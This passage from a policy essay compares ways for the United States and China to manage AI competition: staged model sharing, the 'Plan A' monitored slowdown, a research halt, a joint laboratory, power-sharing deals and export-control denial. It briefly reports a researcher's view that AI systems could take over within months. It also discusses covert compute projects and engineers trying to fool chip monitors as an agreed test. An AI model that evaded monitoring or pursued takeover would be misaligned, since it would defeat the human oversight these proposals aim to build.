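### Moving faster

The leader could also try to speed up the sequence. In 1963 Moscow answered Kennedy's speech within days, and China could give some things in return, such as safety test results, almost as quickly. At one step a week, the leader could finish all 26 easy tests in six months.

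The concessions that matter most are slower, as the 28 months between Gorbachev's testing moratorium and the INF Treaty suggest. Fast steps also give the leader less time to learn about the rival. If investigators took six months on average to discover misuse, a week of good behaviour would look almost the same from a hostile rival as from a friendly one. The results of 26 weekly steps would not be independent either, because the same officials would be following the same orders for half a year. Together they might provide only as much evidence as two or three separate tests.

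Running several tests at the same time would work better. In the same quarter, the leader could ask for reports on a class of AI incidents, access to a closed model for testing, and restraint by a hacking group. This would fit five demanding tests into two rounds lasting six months, and would also suit Osgood's preference for initiatives of different kinds. The drawbacks are that the leader would have to offer more before seeing any response, and that a refusal in one area might harm cooperation in the others. The tests would also still fail to detect a rival patient enough to cooperate until they were over.

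### Slowing AI down

If developers slowed down, both states would have more time for each step. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. If Christiano is right, a takeover could happen before the leader had finished five three-month steps, and a pause would be worthwhile regardless of what happened to staged sharing.

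The United States would not gain enough time if it paused unilaterally. If China kept its present pace, a US lead of four to ten months would run out before the 15 months of demanding tests were over. If the United States slowed to half speed instead, a six-month lead would last a year, which is enough for four steps. But by the end of that year China would have caught up, and the United States would have no better model left to offer.

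A joint slowdown would avoid this, but China would have to agree to it, and each state would need a way to check that the other was complying. The two governments would need that agreement at the beginning, before staged sharing had built the trust that was supposed to make it possible.

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay by Charlie Andrade, gives a reason to seek rules early anyway. Perhaps two dozen organisations in the two countries hold frontier chips and model weights, and most have close ties to their governments. Andrade argues that a rule the two states negotiated now would bind these developers, but that in five years commercial networks and open-weight models might have spread the technology too widely for such a rule to work. On that estimate, the United States would still be running the 26 easy tests when the chance to agree on rules passed.

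## Agreements that do not depend on trust

Some alternatives to staged sharing, including a joint slowdown, rely on inspection so that each state knows what the other is doing. Others are designed to work without that knowledge. All of them still require at least one side to trust something.

| Arrangement | What a state has to trust | When | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged sharing | That a rival which behaved well in small steps will do so in large ones | Mostly at weight transfer | The leader can end API access but cannot take weights back |
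| Plan A (a monitored slowdown) | The monitoring equipment, and the rival's lasting support for the deal | Throughout | Both sides lose their newest data centres but keep the published research |
| A monitored halt | The same, and that nobody is doing forbidden research | Throughout, perhaps for decades | The race resumes |
| Joint laboratory | That the rival has no better laboratory of its own | At the start | Both sides keep the latest model |
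| Early power-sharing deal | That the winner will still share after winning | Once one side is ahead | The loser can do little |
| Denying access | Nothing, for the leader | Never, for the leader | The rival catches up without having accepted any limits |

### How Plan A would work

The most detailed of these proposals is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario like the group's earlier *AI 2027*, but is offered as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the idea is to spread the most dangerous part of AI development over about a decade instead of a single year.

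The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, calls the deal "trustless" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Each state should be better off with it even if it expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. The main elements are as follows:

1. The two states take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors can check that the factories ship only to licensed buyers.
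2. They find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The plan's authors think the two states could trace 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side installs and checks equipment that shows what the other side's chips are doing.
4. They pause the training of new models while they negotiate. Training then resumes under a ceiling on capabilities, which both states raise at the same time and by the same amount.
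5. Developers publish their algorithms and training code but keep their models' weights secret. Anyone can then spot a dangerous line of research and call for a ban.

The equipment in the third step does not exist yet, and Alexander writes that getting it ready would take one to two years. Until then, the two states would have to rely mainly on people on site, who can count chips far more easily than they can tell what the chips are computing.

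Some chips would also stay hidden. By the plan's estimates, a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power, and an American one could probably do about as well. Such a project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. This is one reason the plan aims to finish by 2040. One author still sees about a 20% chance that a covert project would overtake the deal, or come close enough to force the others to abandon it.

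They consider an open breakdown more likely. They estimate that the agreement has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously declining in its first ten years, a steady risk of almost 7% a year. If the two dangers were independent, the chance of avoiding both for a decade would be 40%. Alexander points to the mixed record of arms control. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted about three decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

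The authors recommend the plan anyway because they think the alternative is so bad. One of them puts the chance of a great future at 95% if the two states carry out the plan well for ten years, and at 20% if nobody slows down. The 95% figure excludes cases where the deal falls apart, so it reflects what the plan could achieve more than how likely it is to succeed.

### Data centres within the rival's reach

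Under Plan A, both states would keep building chips during the slowdown. With more computing power, developers could use safer but less efficient kinds of AI, such as models that reason in readable text. Chips are also easier to guard than ideas, which can leak to a covert project. But if the deal collapsed, the extra chips would make the renewed race much faster.

One proposal is to put each side's new data centres where the other side could easily attack them. It is called "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. The United States would build in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build in Canada, next to the United States. Mongolia and Canada would receive payments and jobs. If the deal fell apart, American staff could not defend a site in Mongolia against the Chinese army, but they could wreck the chips before leaving. China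 could do the same in Canada. As a further safeguard, each side's chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other side.

The proposal deliberately places the data centres close to the rival. If they were further away, the two states might fight over them, the owner might manage to keep them, or the rival might decide that an attack was not worth the trouble. Each state would keep a smaller reserve of chips at home, in proportion to what it had before the deal, so that if the deal collapsed, both would return to roughly the old balance.

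### Objections to Plan A

Tom Davidson doubts that either state would carry out the destruction. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he calculates that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The 2040 figure is hard to believe, because some experiments take days however many chips a developer has. But even two weeks would leave governments very little time to react.

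In that time, the other side would have to detect the breach, destroy the data centres before the cheater copied its weights to safety, and be willing to lose its own data centres in return. Davidson worries most that it would be unwilling to accept that loss. Nuclear deterrence works because each state fears retaliation, but under Plan A that fear would protect the cheater. If the United States broke the deal, China could punish it only by giving up its own new data centres, and by then perhaps also the factories and robots that made up most of its economy.

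The destruction would also leave China weaker relative to the United States. By 2040 in the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%, but the reserves are still split in the old proportions of 80% and 8%. The American advantage would therefore grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1.

Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, in which the two states stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. This would make covert projects more dangerous, because software leaks. But it would be easier to correct, since states can add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already paid for. Davidson is not sure which approach is safer.

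Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), objects that the plan gives the two states no procedure for settling disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after their release. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators think it is fine, and the two presidents settle it by bargaining, threatening and yelling at each other. The critic doubts that any government would give its rival the power to wreck much of its economy without first agreeing on rules for such disputes.

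One of the plan's authors replied that the team would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one, and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present. The critic answered that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear signal, because radar shows when missiles are on their way, whereas experts would argue about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A state might even trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons, for example because its own economy relied less on chips than its rival's. This seems the most serious objection about trust. Inspection would show each state what the other was doing, but each would still have to trust the other's judgement for as long as the deal lasted.

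The two states would also have to agree on who ends up ahead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms most likely to attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would find hardest to accept. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) argues that China would agree because its present position is terrible and it will realize this as AI improves. Its authors have conceded elsewhere that this argument weakens if China catches up, though the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

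Krier, a former British government employee, objects to giving states the power to tap data centres' network traffic, as the plan would. Its proponents reply that the US government can already see into American data centres if it wants to, and that the taps would let the public and other countries see as much. That is a fair answer about companies' research, but less so about private users. The critic who noted the missing procedures points out that the plan has elaborate measures to stop either state from leaving the deal, but nothing comparable to stop the states from reading their citizens' conversations with AI.

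### A halt instead of a slowdown

Eight months before Plan A, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter agreement that would stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using today's models. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction.

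The United States and China would lead the proposed agreement through an executive council. It would ban training a model with more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility.

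Limits on computing power would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers get the same result with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 after a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. They therefore want to ban the research that leads to such improvements. Inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. This is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

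Plan A does almost the reverse, since it requires developers to publish their algorithms. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that someone would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that tracking chips would then not help. An author replied that the plan does try to slow such research, and that forbidding researchers to share ideas would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. A ban on research would also require more trust than a limit on chips, because a few scientists working on a forbidden algorithm are harder for inspectors to detect than a large data centre with its own power supply.

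A state leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and spend that time handing over or disabling its large groups of chips. Scher and colleagues admit that such rules can fail, as they did when North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. They suggest that states wanting more protection could install switches in each other's data centres to shut them down permanently, or could both move important data centres to third countries, as in Plan A.

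The choice between a halt and a slowdown depends mainly on how long an agreement would last. If a halt could hold for decades, researchers would have time to make superintelligence safe before anyone took further risks. Plan A argues that even a well-run halt could easily collapse within a decade or so. If it did, developers would resume the race without having studied more capable models under controlled conditions.

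### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib think any kind of AI disarmament is unrealistic. A state that stops improving AI gives up medicines and wealth as well as weapons, whereas one that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals. The joint laboratory they propose would keep AI's benefits. It might be formed by merging a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version.

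The best argument for developing models jointly is that there would be no final stage at which one side could betray the other. Both states would have each new model from the moment it existed, and ideas that leaked between American and Chinese researchers would help the project. Neither state would have to cut corners on safety for fear of losing the race. If the partners fell out, each would keep the latest model, so neither would suddenly be at the other's mercy.

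The leader would have to share its best researchers and methods at the beginning, before it had any evidence of how its rival would behave. It would also have to share computing power. By Epoch AI's 2025 figures, an equal split would require the United States to give China the use of about 30% of the world's total. Each state would also have to believe that the other had no better laboratory hidden. Goldstein and Salib rely on making the joint laboratory so well resourced that no other could compete with it. But a government that suspected a secret laboratory would want to know where the other side's chips were, which is the problem Plan A is meant to solve.

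### Deals made before anyone has won

Two states that do not know which of them will become dominant could agree in advance to share the winner's gains. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares this to insurance, which a homeowner can buy only before the house burns down.

In its example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining an overwhelming advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Suppose each state cares about proportional gains, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The gamble is then worth as much as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each state 5,000. The United States would prefer the equal split unless it thought its chance of winning was above about 92%.

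A deal is possible even when one side is well ahead, as long as the shares are unequal. If the American chance were 95%, then by the same formula the United States would want at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and China would gain from anything above 1.6. These figures depend heavily on the assumption about proportional gains, and a government that valued supremacy for its own sake would want much more.

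The winner would have every reason to break its promise, and no court could stop it. To prevent this, the two states could grow at the same pace, with each punishing the other's small violations before they added up to a decisive lead. They could also hand enforcement to AI systems that they had designed together, but nobody has tested this. A more modest deal might cover only the next 20 years of resources and leave the rest for later, but each side would then have a reason to race for the stronger position before talks reopened. At the start, when neither side hands over anything, such deals require less trust than staged sharing, but they require far more at the end.

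### Keeping the lead by denying access

The remaining option is to share nothing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the strongest case for it. The company wants the United States to close loopholes in its chip export controls and stop Chinese developers from distilling American models. It believes these measures could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper cites a projection that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

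Anthropic argues that a large lead would be good for safety because developers in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. The company supports talks with Chinese experts but thinks they would go best if the United States were far ahead. It also stands to benefit from the controls, which would hurt its Chinese competitors most. However, executives at leading Chinese laboratories themselves say that a chip shortage is holding them back.

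The great attraction of denial is that the leader doesn't have to trust anyone. But denial does nothing to reassure the rival, so the danger of theft or a preventive attack remains. The rival will also have made no commitments if it catches up anyway.

Denial could still leave room for sharing later. With a lead of 24 months, the United States could complete all 15 months of demanding tests before the model it was sharing became obsolete. But the new export controls would make its offers look less sincere.

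### Combining inspection with staged sharing

Inspection and staged sharing would help each other most in the early years. If the monitoring equipment takes one to two years to build, the leader has time for four to eight three-month steps before it is ready. A trustworthy rival would need seven or eight of the demanding tests on average, so much of the testing could be over by then.

The same steps could serve as the equipment's first trials. For example, the United States could host an ageing model in a guarded data centre in China and let Chinese inspectors monitor an American data centre of similar size. By agreement, each side's engineers could then try to fool the other's monitors, perhaps by disguising a training run as ordinary customer use. If the monitors failed, the United States might lose an old model, but that would be a small loss for learning that they don't work.

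Even the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose might begin with small steps. In one path they sketch, the two states first promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI. They then exchange confidential annual reports and warn each other of large training runs. They test their monitoring on each other before the full agreement takes effect. None of these steps involves sharing a model, but the leading state could add API access or a hosted copy to make the early steps more attractive.

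Good monitors would also shorten later steps. If monitoring cut the average time to discover misuse from the six months assumed earlier to one month, investigators would find the same share of cases in two weeks that they would otherwise find in three months. This would work only for misuse that leaves traces on the monitored machines. Monitoring would also let the rival offer limits on dangerous development that the leader could check.

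The two approaches conflict over weights. Plan A advises against releasing the weights of frontier models, partly because a covert project could use a capable model to reach superintelligence much sooner. A leader that transferred weights to its rival would give that head start to any covert project the rival ran on hidden chips. If the two states adopted Plan A, sharing would therefore have to stop at hosted deployment. API access would also lose much of its value as a reward, because the plan would make new models available to everyone in the world.

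The combination would still need trust in the first year or two, before anyone knew whether the monitors worked. It would need more trust whenever the evidence was unclear, because someone would have to decide whether a strange pattern in a data centre was a fault or a breach, and a wrong guess could end the agreement. Monitors also cannot show whether the rival's next government will want to keep the deal, and a leader that agreed to Plan A would be vulnerable to that government too.
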